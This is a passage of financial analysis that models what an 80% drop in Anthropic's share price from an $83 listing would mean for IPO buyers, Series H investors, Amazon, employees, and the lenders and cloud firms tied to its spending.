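From its peak in 2000 to its low in 2002, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 78%. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80% from the listing price of $83, they would cost $16.60. The losses would vary greatly with when each investor bought:

- People who bought in the IPO would lose about $75 billion of the $93.5 billion they paid. Individual investors could bear up to $15 billion of that.
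- Series H investors who paid $58.90 a share would lose 72%.
- Amazon's shares and notes would still be worth about $58 billion, more than three times the $18 billion it invested. But it would have to reverse much of the profit it has reported on them.

Employees with old options would still gain, though many would have far less than they expected. Recent hires who received shares at 2026 prices would lose most of that part of their pay.

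Small investors may be the least prepared. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that they are more likely than professionals to take Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate of its potential market at face value. Many other people own the shares through pension plans and mutual funds without having chosen them.

A fall in the share price alone would not stop Anthropic from paying its bills. If its sales collapsed too, the losses would spread to Broadcom and the lenders behind its chip leases, and to cloud companies with data centres they could no longer fill. An AI crash would do more damage if companies had borrowed to pay for the data centres, because a lender that isn't repaid may be unable to pay its own creditors, whereas shareholders can lose only what they invested.
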